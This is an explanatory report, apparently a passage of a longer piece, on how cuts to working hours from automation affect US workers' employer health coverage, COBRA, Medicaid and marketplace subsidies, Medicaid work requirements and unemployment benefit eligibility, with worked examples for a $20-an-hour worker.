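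An employer using the look-back method first chooses a measurement period of three to twelve months and averages each person's weekly hours over it. It may then take up to 90 days for administration, during which people already enrolled stay covered. The stability period comes next. For people who averaged at least 30 hours a week, it must last at least six months and be no shorter than the measurement period. The employer must treat those people as full-time for the whole stability period, however few hours they work, as long as they remain employees.

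The regulation illustrates this with a measurement period from 15 October to 14 October and a stability period covering the following calendar year. Suppose the $20 worker has worked 36 hours a week for years at an employer that uses those dates. If their hours fall to 28 on 1 January 2027, they stay covered through 2027 because of their earlier hours. Their average for the measurement period ending in October 2027 is 29.7 hours, so coverage ends on 31 December 2027. If the cut comes one month later, on 1 February, the average is 30.4 hours and the worker stays covered through 2028.

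| Method | Protection ends if hours fall on 1 January 2027 | Protection ends if hours fall on 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | January 2027 | February 2027 |
| Look-back with early switch | 30 April 2027 | 31 May 2027 |
| Look-back with full stability period | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |

The early switch in the table is an exception that can remove most of the delay. An employer may move a worker to the monthly method from the fourth full month after a change to a job or status in which it would not expect them to average 30 hours a week. The employer must have offered the worker adequate coverage more or less from the start of the job, and the worker must average less than 30 hours in each of the three months after the change. A formal move to a 28-hour contract fits this description well, but a slow drift from 36 hours to 28 may not, because no single change marks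 the new status. Gradual automation might therefore leave a worker insured for longer than an announced cut of the same size.

Workers recently hired for full-time jobs have less protection because the employer tests their hours month by month until they have been employed for a whole measurement period. Using measurement periods also delays a worker's return to coverage. If the $20 worker lost insurance at the end of 2028 and went back to 36 hours the next day, the employer could wait until January 2030 to offer it again.

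All these dates concern penalties. An employer that withdrew coverage during a stability period might have to pay one, but the mandate itself would not require it to restore the insurance.

### Keeping the plan through COBRA

A worker who loses coverage after a cut in hours can usually stay on the employer's plan for up to 18 months under COBRA, a 1985 federal law that applies to employers with at least 20 workers. The law treats a reduction in hours like the loss of a job. The employer can charge the worker the full premium plus a 2% administration fee.

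At KFF's average premium, that comes to about $10,000 a year, up from the $1,672 the worker paid before. The COBRA premium would take 34% of gross pay at 28 hours a week and 53% at 18. A family plan would cost about $28,870, or nearly everything the worker earns at 28 hours. COBRA is therefore most useful to someone who is in the middle of expensive treatment or expects to find other coverage within a few months.

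COBRA's 18 months normally run from the cut in hours, so a long stability period can use up some or all of them. A plan may instead count the 18 months from the day coverage ends.

### The employer's choice between nine workers and twelve

Suppose a large insurer has twelve claims clerks who each work 36 hours a week at $20 an hour, 432 hours in all. Software cuts the hours the insurer needs by a quarter, to 324. It can keep nine clerks on 36 hours or all twelve on 27. Wages are $336,960 a year either way, but at 27 hours the insurer no longer has to insure any of the clerks. The table compares this with two smaller cuts, assuming that every eligible clerk takes single coverage at the average price.

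| Weekly hours needed | If the insurer dismisses people | Premium cost a year | If it shortens every week equally | Premium cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 396 | 11 people at 36 hours | $89,452 | 12 people at 33 hours | $97,584 |
| 360 | 10 people at 36 hours | $81,320 | 12 people at 30 hours | $97,584 |
| 324 | 9 people at 36 hours | $73,188 | 12 people at 27 hours | $0 |

If the required hours fall by a sixth or less, sharing the cut equally keeps everyone at 30 hours or more, and the insurer saves $8,132 for each person it dismisses. Just beyond that point, shorter weeks become much cheaper. The threshold depends on the length of the original week. If the clerks had started at 40 hours, a cut of a quarter would have left all twelve at exactly 30 hours, still full-time, and dismissing three of them would have been cheaper.

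An insurer willing to treat its clerks differently could also use the 30-hour threshold after a smaller cut in total hours. To reach 396 hours, it could keep eight clerks on 36 hours and put four on 27, below the threshold. Its premium cost would fall to $65,056, less than it would pay after dismissing one clerk.

The look-back method makes shorter weeks less attractive at first. Dismissing three clerks quickly ends the insurer's contributions for them, but cutting all twelve to 27 hours may leave it paying for twelve plans until the stability period ends. If that took 23 months, shorter weeks would not save the insurer more in total than the dismissals until about two and a half years after the cut. With the early switch, they would save more within the first year.

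Employers clearly consider more than premiums. If premiums were all that mattered, the insurer would have cut hours before it had the software, because sixteen people on 27 hours could have done the original 432 hours of work with no insurance bill. One restraint is the risk of losing staff. A clerk who goes from 36 hours to 27 loses 38% of combined pay and employer contributions, and those who can most easily find another job are likely to leave first. But the cost of replacing them may not be enough to change the decision. KFF found that 74% of eligible workers take up their employer's plan. At that rate, the saving from shortening twelve clerks' weeks would fall to about $54,000. If each replacement cost $6,000, nine of the twelve would have to leave within a year to cancel it out.

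Dillender, Heinrich and Houseman (2022), in *Effects of the Affordable Care Act on Part-Time Employment*, note that cutting established hours can lower morale and that rearranging shifts can disrupt a business. Twelve people on short weeks also need more handovers than nine on longer ones. Employers also face a legal risk, because ERISA, the main federal law on workplace benefits, forbids them to penalise workers to prevent those workers from getting a benefit. An employer that cut hours because software had removed the work would have a better defence than one that cut them to save on premiums.

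KFF's survey suggests that employers would rather raise the share of the premium that workers pay than restrict eligibility. When large firms expected higher health costs for 2026, 44% raised that share, while 4% reduced or tightened eligibility for certain benefits.

### What happened when the mandate arrived

The best test of whether employers cut hours to avoid insuring people is how they responded when the federal mandate was introduced. It applied to nearly the whole country at once, so researchers had to find a comparison group that it did not affect. Dillender and colleagues used Hawaii, which has had a stricter mandate since 1974. Private employers there must insure people who work more than 20 hours a week, so the federal rule gave them no new reason to keep anyone below 30 hours.

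The researchers used monthly household survey data from 2003 to 2016 to compare the change in part-time work in Hawaii with the change in the other states. They concentrated on retail, accommodation and food services, where many workers had no insurance offer and employers already used short shifts. In these industries, the share of workers who were involuntarily working less than 30 hours a week rose by 1.8 percentage points more outside Hawaii, or 2.5 points when people who reported exactly 30 hours were included. These increases amount to 500,000 to 700,000 people, or 17% to 24% of those in these industries who had been working at least 30 hours for a larger employer without an offer of insurance. Most of the movement was from 31 to 40 hours a week down to 21 to 30.

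A comparison that depends on one small state could easily reflect something peculiar to that state. To check, Dillender and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times, each time with a different state or the District of Columbia in Hawaii's place. For involuntary part-time work under 30 hours, only three of the 50 gave a larger effect than Hawaii, and for 30 hours or less none did. The result also held after adjustments for Hawaii's economy. The timing is harder to explain, because the gap opened in 2011, four years before any employer could owe a penalty. Employers may have been preparing early, as some told reporters at the time. But the country was also recovering from a deep recession, and the researchers suggest that some employers never restored the hours they had cut during it. That would be a weaker response to the rule than making new cuts.

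Even and Macpherson (2019) compared occupations instead of states. In the final version of their paper, they found that involuntary part-time work had grown more in occupations where the mandate affected more workers. They estimated that the mandate had put about 700,000 additional people without a college degree into such work. That total is close to the upper estimate from the Hawaii comparison, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the effect is distributed differently across industries in the two studies. Dillender and colleagues found no increase outside retail, accommodation and food services, and they say that only about 250,000 of Even and Macpherson's 700,000 were in those industries.

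Two other studies found little or no sign that employers cut hours to avoid the mandate. Mathur, Slavov and Strain (2016) compared the number of people working 25 to 29 hours a week with the number working 31 to 35, using data from 2008 to 2014. If employers were avoiding the mandate, the first group should have grown faster in the industries, occupations and wage groups most exposed to it, but it did not. Moriya, Selden and Simon (2016) used the same household survey from 2005 to 2015 and found no overall rise in part-time work. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study finds ACA does not promote part-time employment* presented this result as debunking the fear of such a rise. The study did find some increase among less educated workers, but this could have continued an earlier trend.

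Much of the disagreement arises because the studies covered groups with different shares of workers likely to be affected. At most 5% of US workers held jobs where the mandate would require a new offer of insurance. If employers had moved a fifth of them into part-time work, the national part-time rate would have risen by at most one percentage point, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. When Dillender and colleagues applied their method to all industries together, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

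The choice of outcome also matters, because the number of people who want short hours and the number who have no alternative may change in opposite directions, and a study that combines them can miss both changes. Rounding is a further weakness in the comparison by Mathur and colleagues. People tend to round their hours to the nearest five, so someone whose week fell from 40 hours to 28 might report 30 and appear in neither of the groups compared. The estimates were also too imprecise to rule out an effect concentrated in a few industries. Together, the four studies make it likely that some employers of low-paid service workers kept hours below 30 because of the mandate, and unlikely that employers in general did. Even the highest estimate from the Hawaii comparison is about 0.5% of the workforce.

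### Whether the findings apply to office work

The people in these studies differ from most workers whose jobs AI is changing. They were working at least 30 hours without an offer of insurance, and the mandate made them more expensive to employ. Most office workers already have an offer. In an older Bureau of Labor Statistics release, 94% of workers in management, business and financial occupations had access to medical benefits, compared with 52% in service occupations. An employer that has paid for someone's insurance for years has already decided that the person is worth the cost.

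Pay also matters, because the employer's $8,132 is 26% of annual wages for someone working 30 hours a week at $20 an hour, but about 10% for someone earning $80,000. In the Hawaii comparison, involuntary short-hours work rose by 4 to 6 percentage points among workers earning less than $10 an hour and by about 1 point among those earning more. Office employers also have less experience with short shifts. A person who starts at 40 hours a week has to lose more than ten hours to fall below the threshold, while studies of AI have so far found savings of about an hour a week.

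However, automation removes one of the main costs of cutting workers' hours below the threshold. A shop that cuts a cashier from 36 hours to 27 to avoid insuring them has to find someone else for the other nine hours, but when software has taken over nine hours of a clerk's work, nobody needs to fill them. No study of the mandate's introduction could have measured how employers respond to that difference. The evidence probably applies best to hourly office jobs with modest pay and flexible schedules, such as claims processing and customer support, where the employer's costs and savings are most like a retailer's. For salaried professionals working 40 hours a week, dismissal or a hiring freeze would usually be cheaper.

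## Medicaid and subsidised insurance when hours or pay fall

A worker who loses an employer's health plan after a cut to 28 hours a week can often get insurance that the government subsidises or provides. Eligibility depends mainly on household income and state, and people with lower pay usually get more help. But in some states the help stops once income falls below the federal poverty line, and a new federal rule requires many low-income adults to work or earn a minimum amount to stay insured.

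The two main programmes are Medicaid and the ACA marketplaces. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states run together, covers people with low incomes at little or no cost to them. The marketplaces sell private plans, and a federal tax credit pays part of the premium.

### How help changes as income falls

The premium tax credit normally goes to people with incomes between 100% and 400% of the poverty line (ThinkAdvisor, *IRS Announces 2026 Contribution Threshold for Premium Tax Credit Eligibility Purposes*, 2025). For a person living alone, that range is $15,960 to $63,840 for 2027 marketplace plans, judging by the income limits in healthinsurance.org's guide *2027 ACA open enrollment*. Congress suspended the upper limit from 2021 to 2025, but it returned in 2026 and also applies to 2027 plans (Gaba, *Navigating TrumpCare 2.0*, 2026).

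The credit covers the difference between a set share of the buyer's income and the price of a benchmark plan, which is the second-cheapest "silver" plan in the area. For 2027, the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-26* (2026) sets that share at 2.15% for people below 133% of the poverty line, rising to 10.22% for those at 300% to 400%.

At 28 hours a week, the $20 worker earns 182% of the poverty line and would pay about 5.9% of income, or $1,720 a year, for the benchmark plan. Workers pay an average of $1,672 toward an employer's plan, so the tax credit replaces most of the employer's lost contribution. The new plan may have a higher deductible or fewer doctors to choose from, however. Under the more generous credits that expired at the end of 2025, the same worker would have paid about $370.

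A worker cannot get the credit while an employer offers them affordable coverage. Someone whose employer keeps them insured through a stability period therefore has to wait for the credit until the period ends.

The 400% limit is a maximum, so a pay cut can help someone just above it. If a person buys a benchmark plan that costs $8,000 a year and their income falls from $65,000 to $63,000, they become eligible for a credit of about $1,560, which replaces most of the lost pay. Older people pay higher premiums, and someone with a $15,000 plan would receive a credit of about $8,560, far more than the $2,000 they lost.

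Medicaid covers adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line in Washington, D.C., and the 40 states that expanded it under the ACA. Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the 2026 limit for one person as $22,025. The worker earning $20 an hour would reach that limit at about 21 hours a week.

### The gap below the poverty line

Congress wrote the ACA on the assumption that every state would expand Medicaid, so it provided no tax credit for most people below the poverty line. In 2012 the Supreme Court allowed states to refuse the expansion. In most states that refused, adults without children usually cannot get Medicaid however little they earn, and parents qualify only at very low incomes. People who earn too little for the credit but do not qualify for Medicaid are in what health researchers call the coverage gap.

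ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) lists seven states that have not joined the Medicaid expansion: Alabama, Florida, Kansas, Mississippi, South Carolina, Texas and Wyoming. Georgetown CCF, a research centre on health coverage for families, describes narrower programmes in three other states. Wisconsin and Georgia cover some adults with incomes up to the poverty line, though Georgia requires them to work. Tennessee covers parents and other caretakers up to the same limit.

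The table shows the $20 worker in both kinds of state under the 2027 marketplace rules. It assumes the worker lives alone, has no other income and has no offer of employer insurance.

| Hours a week | Yearly pay | Share of poverty line | State with expansion, such as Nebraska | State without it, such as Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $29,120 | 182% | Benchmark plan for about $1,720 a year | Benchmark plan for about $1,720 a year |
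| 18 | $18,720 | 117% | Medicaid | Benchmark plan for about $400 a year |
| 15 | $15,600 | 98% | Medicaid | No Medicaid and no tax credit |

At 15 hours a week in Texas, the worker's pay for the year is $360 below the poverty line, a gap that 18 more hours of work in the year would close. If the benchmark plan costs $8,000, a worker whose week falls from 18 hours to 15 loses $3,120 in pay and about $7,600 in tax credit. At full price, the plan would take 51% of gross pay. The worker would also pay any price increase in full, and average marketplace premiums rose by 13% for 2027, according to KFF's *Affordable Care Act*.

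A worker can also fall into the gap without losing any pay, because the poverty line usually rises each year. The line for 2026 marketplace plans was $15,650. A person in Texas who earned a steady $15,800 would have qualified for the credit in 2026 but not in 2027.

Having a child raises these thresholds because the poverty line increases by $5,680 for each additional person in the household. For a parent with one child, the line is $21,640, and a parent earning $20 an hour would fall below it at just under 21 hours a week. In Texas, that parent would be in the coverage gap at 18 hours, although the child could probably get public coverage. In Nebraska, the parent would qualify for Medicaid even at 28 hours.

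### Yearly forecasts and monthly tests

The marketplace bases the credit on forecast income for the calendar year, while Medicaid uses a new applicant's current monthly income, so Medicaid responds faster to a cut in hours. Suppose the worker earning $20 an hour works 36 hours a week from January to June with an employer's plan, then drops to 18 hours and loses the plan. Monthly pay falls to $1,560, below Medicaid's limit of about $1,835. In Nebraska, the worker could get Medicaid in July, even though income for the year will be 176% of the poverty line.

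In Texas the same worker would need a marketplace plan, and the premium tax credit would be based on the whole year's pay. The benchmark plan would cost about $130 a month from July, compared with $34 for someone who had worked 18 hours a week all year. The worker would not get the larger credit until January.

The yearly forecast can also delay the loss of the credit. If a Texan's hours fall from 18 to 15 a week in July, their income for the year is still $17,160, which is above the poverty line, so the credit continues until December. If hours fall further and the year's income ends up below the line, Treasury regulations generally let people keep credits that the government paid on an honest forecast. To qualify for the following year, the worker on 15 hours a week must realistically expect to work 18 extra hours over the year. If they knowingly invent those hours, they may have to repay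 the full amount.

The repayment risk is larger when hours recover. The government pays the credit to the insurer in advance and settles the difference through the worker's tax return. If a Texan forecasts 18 hours a week for the whole year but starts working 28 in July without telling the marketplace, they will owe about $610. In 2025, the repayment cap for a single person with that income was $375, according to Georgetown CHIR's *What to Expect for Open Enrollment, 2026 Edition*. The 2025 budget law abolished the caps from 2026, so people must now repay the full excess, as KFF's *8 Things to Watch for the 2026 ACA Open Enrollment Period* explains.

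Workers can also miss the chance to enrol. Those who lose an employer's plan usually have 60 days to buy a marketplace plan. Until recently, people with low incomes could also enrol at other times of the year, but Georgetown CHIR reports that Congress has permanently ended this option. Someone who misses the deadline may have to wait for the next annual enrolment period, unless they qualify for Medicaid, which accepts applications all year.

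### The new Medicaid work requirement

The 2025 budget law adds a minimum threshold to Medicaid in the states that expanded it. *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, sets out the details. The requirement applies to adults aged 19 to 64 in the expansion group and in some similar state programmes. Exempt groups include pregnant women, people caring for a child under 14 or a disabled person, and people the state considers "medically frail".

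Everyone else can qualify in a given month by doing 80 hours of work, community service or a work programme, by studying at least half time, or by combining these activities. They can also qualify with a monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Seasonal workers can meet the income test with their average monthly income over the previous six months.

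New applicants must show that they met the requirement in the month before they applied, or for up to three months before if the state chooses. People already enrolled must have met it in at least one month since their last renewal, and states can require more months. If a state cannot confirm this from its own data, it must give the person 30 days to prove that they qualify or are exempt. Anyone who loses coverage can reapply at any time.

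The requirement takes effect nationally on 1 January 2027, but on 13 November 2026 CMS said states could wait until 1 July to deny or end coverage for people who don't meet it. States that wait must still check whether people comply. ABC News reported in late November that about a dozen states planned to use the extra time and that all had until 11 December to decide. Iowa planned to go ahead on 1 December. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes.

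### Why the income route matters

At 18 hours a week, the worker paid $20 an hour works 78 hours a month, two short of the 80-hour requirement. The worker still qualifies through income, earning $1,560 a month, nearly three times the $580 needed. Without the income route, the worker would have to find and document two more hours of work or volunteering. At 15 hours a week, the worker works 65 hours and earns $1,300 a month, so still qualifies with more than twice the income needed.

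A person with a higher hourly wage needs fewer hours, but also goes above Medicaid's income limit at fewer hours. The table shows both limits for someone living alone.

| Hourly pay | Hours a month to earn $580 | Hours a month to reach Medicaid's income limit |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | 80 | 253 |
| $10 | 58 | 184 |
| $20 | 29 | 92 |
| $40 | 14.5 | 46 |

A worker paid $20 an hour meets the requirement through income by working 29 to about 92 hours a month, or roughly 7 to 21 hours a week. Partial automation would have to remove most of a job before this worker failed it.

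States can also verify compliance more easily through the income route, because the wage records they already collect from employers usually show earnings but not hours. Nebraska's Medicaid director said the state could use income and healthcare data to check 74% of people automatically (Becker's, *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*).

Boston University School of Public Health's *Nearly 1 in 5 Medicaid-eligible Adults in Expansion States Are At Risk* (2026) describes a study that found almost 20% of eligible adults at risk of not meeting the minimum hours. Counting only hours overstates the risk for people like the $20 worker, who can work too few hours and still qualify on income.

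### Who could still fall short

People with very few paid hours are most at risk. At 6 hours a week, the $20 worker would earn $520 a month and would need other activities to reach 80 hours. The income route doesn't help someone on the federal minimum wage, who needs 80 hours either way.

Workers with irregular hours can fail the income requirement even when their average income is high enough. Suppose a person paid $20 an hour alternates between working 40 hours one month and 20 the next. Their income averages $600 a month but falls to $400 every second month. They would qualify in a state that requires only one qualifying month between renewals, but not in one that requires every month to qualify. The six-month average would solve this, but only seasonal workers can use it.

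An unpaid gap is most dangerous just before a first application. If someone is still employed but has no work or pay in March, and they apply for Medicaid in April, the state will look at March and find no hours or pay. If they had applied in March, it would have looked at February. A person already enrolled has more protection. If their pay falls below $580 a month from 1 February 2028 and their renewals are at the end of June and December, January's pay could still qualify them at the June renewal. They would fail the December renewal, 11 months after the cut.

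Self-employed people have more trouble proving their income and hours. Medicaid counts their income after business expenses, so a freelancer with $1,500 in sales and $1,000 in costs has only $500 toward the $580. They may also have no employer to confirm their hours. Nebraska Appleseed opposes the rule, and its *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements* quotes a therapist who worries about reporting her work because her schedule changes with her clients' needs.

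A person who fails the requirement cannot switch to a subsidised marketplace plan while their income stays within Medicaid's limits. The 2025 law treats them as still having access to Medicaid, which disqualifies them from the tax credit. At 117% of the poverty line, the $20 worker would pay about $400 a year for the benchmark plan in Texas, but full price in Nebraska after losing Medicaid under the rule.

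### Too little work or too little paperwork

Nebraska introduced the requirement on 1 May 2026, eight months early, and its first results suggest that most people who lose coverage lose it because of paperwork. ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026) reports that more than nine in ten people who faced the requirement at renewal in July and August qualified. Of the 533 people whose coverage the state ended, it found that 43 did not meet the requirement. Most of the others had not shown that they were working or exempt.

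Some of the people with missing documents may also have worked too little, so the 43 cases are a minimum for losses caused by too little work. Nebraska Appleseed counts another 557 applications that the state denied from May to August because people had not proved compliance. It also describes an Omaha man who said he was too disabled to work and lost Medicaid as his cancer treatment was starting. The hospital cancelled his appointments, and he lost more than two months.

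Drew Gonshorowski, Nebraska's Medicaid director, told Tradeoffs that he would judge the process partly by how many people appeal (*Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early*, 2026). Appeals are a useful warning, but they leave out people who never apply and may leave out those who do not understand why they lost coverage. Nebraska Appleseed believes confusion about the rule has deterred many eligible people from applying or renewing, though it accepts that nobody can track how many.

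Nebraska's checks will probably become harder to pass. People renewing in July could use any qualifying month from roughly the previous year. From 2027, people must renew every six months, which halves the number of months that can count and doubles how often they may have to produce documents. If 8% of people failed each check and none returned, 15% would lose coverage within a year.

Arkansas provides better evidence on employment because researchers could compare people subject to its requirement with similar people who were not. From June 2018 the state required some adults to report 80 hours of activity a month, at first only through a website. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a court stopped the programme in 2019. *Comments from Richard Besser, MD, on Medicaid Work Requirements Interim Final Rule* (Besser, 2026) summarises research showing that the share of people without insurance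 rose significantly, but employment and hours worked did not change significantly. People who lost coverage owed an average of more than $2,200 in medical debt. Besser, who heads the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, submitted the comments as a critic of the rule.

The Arkansas programme was short, and its monthly reports were more demanding than the federal checks. With a simpler system, fewer people might lose coverage, but the Arkansas result gives little reason to expect employment to rise.

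In July 2023, Georgia opened a new Medicaid programme for adults below the poverty line, who must document 80 hours of work or other qualifying activity a month to enrol. About 4,300 people enrolled in the first year, compared with the 25,000 the state had expected. At first, people could not qualify through earnings instead of hours, so the worker earning $20 an hour for 15 hours a week would have been 15 hours a month short despite earning $1,300 a month. Georgetown CCF lists Georgia among the states that must apply the new federal rule, under which that income would be enough.

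### The case that the rule raises employment

Supporters argue that people who can work should do so in return for public insurance, and that the requirement will lead more of them into jobs. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the rule "common sense" and questioned whether 20 hours a week was too much to ask, according to Good Morning America. The requirement does create an incentive to work more. A person paid $20 an hour who works 25 hours a month could secure health insurance by working four more hours a month.

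The government's main evidence is ASPE's June 2026 study, *Medicaid Work Requirements Should Incentivize Employment*. It argues that work requirements are most likely to raise employment when states combine clear expectations with help finding and keeping a job. It also estimates that the policy could lift 1.6 to 2.9 million people out of poverty.

ASPE produced the poverty estimate with a computer model of US taxes and benefits. It analysed how many people could meet the requirement and how this would affect their families' incomes. That is a reasonable way to calculate the effect of extra work on a family's income, but it cannot show that the requirement would cause people to find that work. Besser cites two former ASPE directors who concluded that the estimate rests on "completely unrealistic assumptions". *The Trump Administration’s Dubious Case for Work Requirements*, by academics at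 the University of Colorado and Harvard, also argues that the study misrepresents the research.

The number of people who could respond is also limited. Good Morning America cites KFF's finding that about two thirds of Nebraska's adult Medicaid enrollees who are neither elderly nor disabled already work or attend school. Some of the rest will be exempt. If an employer cuts a worker's hours because software took over part of the job, an incentive to work more helps that worker only if another employer has hours to offer.

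CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, estimates that 2.3 million people will lose coverage in 2027 and 3.1 to 3.3 million a year after that (Washington Times, 2026). It made this estimate before it offered states the six-month delay, which should reduce the 2027 figure. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projects that 4.9 to 10.1 million people will lose coverage in 2028.

For 2034, CMS estimates 3.3 million and the Congressional Budget Office estimates about 5.7 million. CBPP (2026), a research group that opposes the requirement, attributes much of the difference to CMS ignoring relevant research. Nebraska's results are too recent to settle the dispute, but they suggest the total will depend heavily on how many people states can verify without asking them for documents.

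## Qualifying for unemployment benefits after a gradual loss of earnings

When a US employer cuts a worker's weekly hours and later ends the job, the worker usually gets less unemployment benefit than after an immediate dismissal. States use recent work to decide who qualifies and how much they receive. Most people on short weeks still qualify, because most states require only a small amount of recent work. The larger loss is in the weekly payment, which falls with their earnings.

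### How states test past work

The base period normally leaves out the latest completed quarter, but most states also accept people who qualify on the latest four quarters. The minimum earnings required over the base period average $2,965 across states and range from $130 in Hawaii to $8,103 in Arizona, according to *How eligibility criteria for unemployment benefits can penalize lower earners* (Jenkins, 2026), a commentary for the Niskanen Center think tank.

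Some states also require a minimum level of earnings in the person's highest-earning quarter. In Arizona, someone on the minimum wage must work at least 390 hours in one quarter, or 30 a week, to earn enough, according to *Section 3. Eligibility*, a reform proposal from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. Arizona's minimum wage is a little over $15 an hour, so the requirement comes to about $5,900.

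Many states also require earnings to be spread over time. They may require pay in at least two quarters, or total pay of at least one and a half times the highest quarter's. These rules exclude people who worked only for one short period, but they rarely exclude people whose hours were cut. The $20-an-hour worker earns $9,360 in a quarter at 36 hours a week, so the second rule requires another $4,680 across the other three quarters, or about six hours of work a week.

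Washington State counts hours instead of earnings, and requires 680 in the base period. Oregon has an earnings minimum, but a worker who falls short can ask the state to look at hours.

The table shows how much work at $20 an hour would meet each test.

| State and main test | Hours needed at $20 an hour | Average week |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii: $130 in the base period | 6.5 in a year | Under 1 hour |
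| Average state: $2,965 in the base period | 148 in a year | 3 hours |
| Utah: $4,800 in the base period | 240 in a year | 5 hours |
| Washington: 680 hours in the base period | 680 in a year | 13 hours |
| Arizona: about $5,900 in one quarter | 295 in a quarter | 23 hours |

After a full base period at 15 hours a week, the worker would still pass everywhere in the table except Arizona, where even 18 hours would not be enough. The worker's yearly pay of $18,720 is more than twice Arizona's minimum total, but the worker earns no more than $4,680 in any quarter. In Washington, the worker would fail only after dropping to about 13 hours a week, or 676 hours a year.

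### Why low-paid workers need more hours

Under an earnings test, people with lower wages must work more hours to qualify. In Utah, a worker on the state's median wage earns the required $4,800 in about 205 hours, while a worker on the minimum wage of $7.25 needs 662. Jenkins calls the difference of 457 hours a low-income penalty, and Utah's is the largest in the country. In 23 states the penalty is at least 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. In Hawaii it is only 4.21 hours, because the earnings requirement is so low.

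The Economic Policy Institute describes Lois Prew, a dishwasher in Massachusetts who worked 10 to 25 hours a week at $11 an hour. After almost a year in the job, she had not earned enough to qualify for unemployment benefits.

In Arizona, a lower hourly rate alone could make a worker ineligible. Someone who works 28 hours a week earns enough to qualify at $20 an hour ($7,280 a quarter) but not at $15.56 an hour ($5,664 a quarter).

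Jenkins proposes that states replace earnings minimums with hours minimums. Utah could require everyone to have worked 205 hours, the number a median earner must now work to qualify. But a high hours minimum can exclude people who currently qualify. Someone who earned $36,000 from 600 hours of work would not qualify in Washington, which has an hours minimum, but would in almost any other state.

### How short weeks reduce the benefit

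Many states calculate the weekly benefit from the highest-earning quarter of the base period. If a state pays 1/26 of that quarter's wages, a person who worked steady hours receives half their weekly pay.

| Hours a week throughout the base period | Pay in the highest quarter | Weekly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | $9,360 | $360 |
| 28 | $7,280 | $280 |
| 18 | $4,680 | $180 |
| 15 | $3,900 | $150 |

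A worker dismissed from a 36-hour week would therefore receive $360 a week, while one dismissed after a full base period at 18 hours would receive $180. Over 26 weeks, the usual maximum, the difference is $4,680. Every state also caps the weekly amount. With a cap of $275, the worker would get the same benefit at 36 hours as at 28, so the first cut in hours would not reduce future benefits.

The worker has lost $720 a week in two steps of $360. The benefit of $180 a week after dismissal replaces half of the second loss, which is reasonable for a job that paid $360, but it replaces none of the first. Some people can claim partial unemployment benefits for the first loss while they are still working, though many earn too much to receive any.

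The highest-quarter formula delays the reduction and then applies it all at once. Suppose the worker's weekly hours fall from 36 to 18 on 1 January 2027. The standard base period includes the last quarter of 2026 for claims made up to the end of March 2028, so the weekly benefit for those claims is $360. If the worker is instead dismissed in the first week of April 2028 and claims then, every quarter in the base period has 18-hour weeks, and the benefit is $180.

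Some states calculate the benefit from pay over the whole base period, which spreads the reduction out. If such a state also paid half of average weekly pay, the benefit would fall by $45 each quarter from July 2027 until it reached $180 in April 2028.

Even when the weekly benefit doesn't fall, the payments may end sooner. Suppose a state limits total benefits to a third of base-period earnings. A worker with one quarter at 36 hours a week and three at 18 has earned $23,400, so the limit is $7,800. At $360 a week, the benefits run out in less than 22 weeks. After a full year at 36 hours, the worker could have collected them for the full 26 weeks.

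### Whether a worker can quit after a large cut

States normally refuse benefits to people who quit without good cause, and they differ on whether a cut in hours is good cause. Washington accepts a reduction of at least 25% in usual hours or usual pay. A cut from 36 hours a week to 28 would not qualify, because it is a reduction of 22%, but a cut to 18 would. If an employer shortened the week in several steps, each below 25%, the worker's claim would depend on which hours the state regarded as usual.

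The Economic Policy Institute wants all states to accept insufficient hours and pay cuts as good cause for quitting. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act*, a bill that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced in July 2025, is narrower. It lists reasons such as a relative's illness, the loss of child care and an employer's breach of labour law. It does not list a lawful cut in hours, though states could add that reason.

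One argument for caution is that quitting can pay as much as staying. The worker who has dropped to 18 hours earns $360 a week. If they quit with good cause while the last quarter at 36 hours is still in the base period, they also receive $360 a week in benefits, before tax. Giving up a secure job would still be risky, because they would have to look for other work and the benefits would stop within about six months. But if they expect the job to disappear anyway, it could be sensible to leave before the benefit halves.

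### How many people receive benefits

The Economic Policy Institute calculates that fewer than three in ten unemployed people in the United States received unemployment benefits in 2019. The share ranged from 59% in New Jersey to 9.5% in North Carolina. It was 41% in Hawaii, the state with the lowest earnings minimum, and 13% in Arizona, the state with the highest. Other rules clearly matter too, since the share was no higher than Arizona's in several states with lower minimums.

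In 2022, nearly 75% of unemployed people had not applied for unemployment benefits, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in Munis's Fortune article *AI job disruption is here*. Of those who did not apply, 55% thought they were ineligible and 17% expected to find work soon. About 55% of applicants received benefits. Together, these figures imply that only about one in seven unemployed people received benefits.

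Some of the people who thought they were ineligible believed so because they had worked too little, and others because they had quit, lost a job through misconduct, done work that the system doesn't cover or already used up their benefits. Lowering the earnings minimum would help only some of them. Others may have misunderstood the rules. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a Columbia University professor who worked in the Department of Labor, told Fortune that many people think quitting always disqualifies them. His research with NELP found that people with more education and higher earnings are much more likely to apply.

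Employers may also contest a claim, partly because US states generally charge higher unemployment taxes to employers whose former workers have claimed more benefits. A worker who quit over a series of small cuts to hours or pay would have a harder case to prove than one the employer dismissed.

### What happens around a qualifying threshold

Applicants who narrowly miss the earnings threshold mostly do not make up for the lost benefit through other programmes, perhaps because many low-paid applicants already receive that help. Leung and O'Leary (2020), in *Unemployment Insurance and Means-Tested Program Interactions*, compared low-paid applicants in Michigan whose earnings were just above and just below the state's minimum. The two groups were otherwise alike, so differences between them could be attributed to the benefit. Those who received unemployment benefits were slightly less likely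 to go on cash welfare, but there was no clear difference in the use of food assistance or Medicaid.

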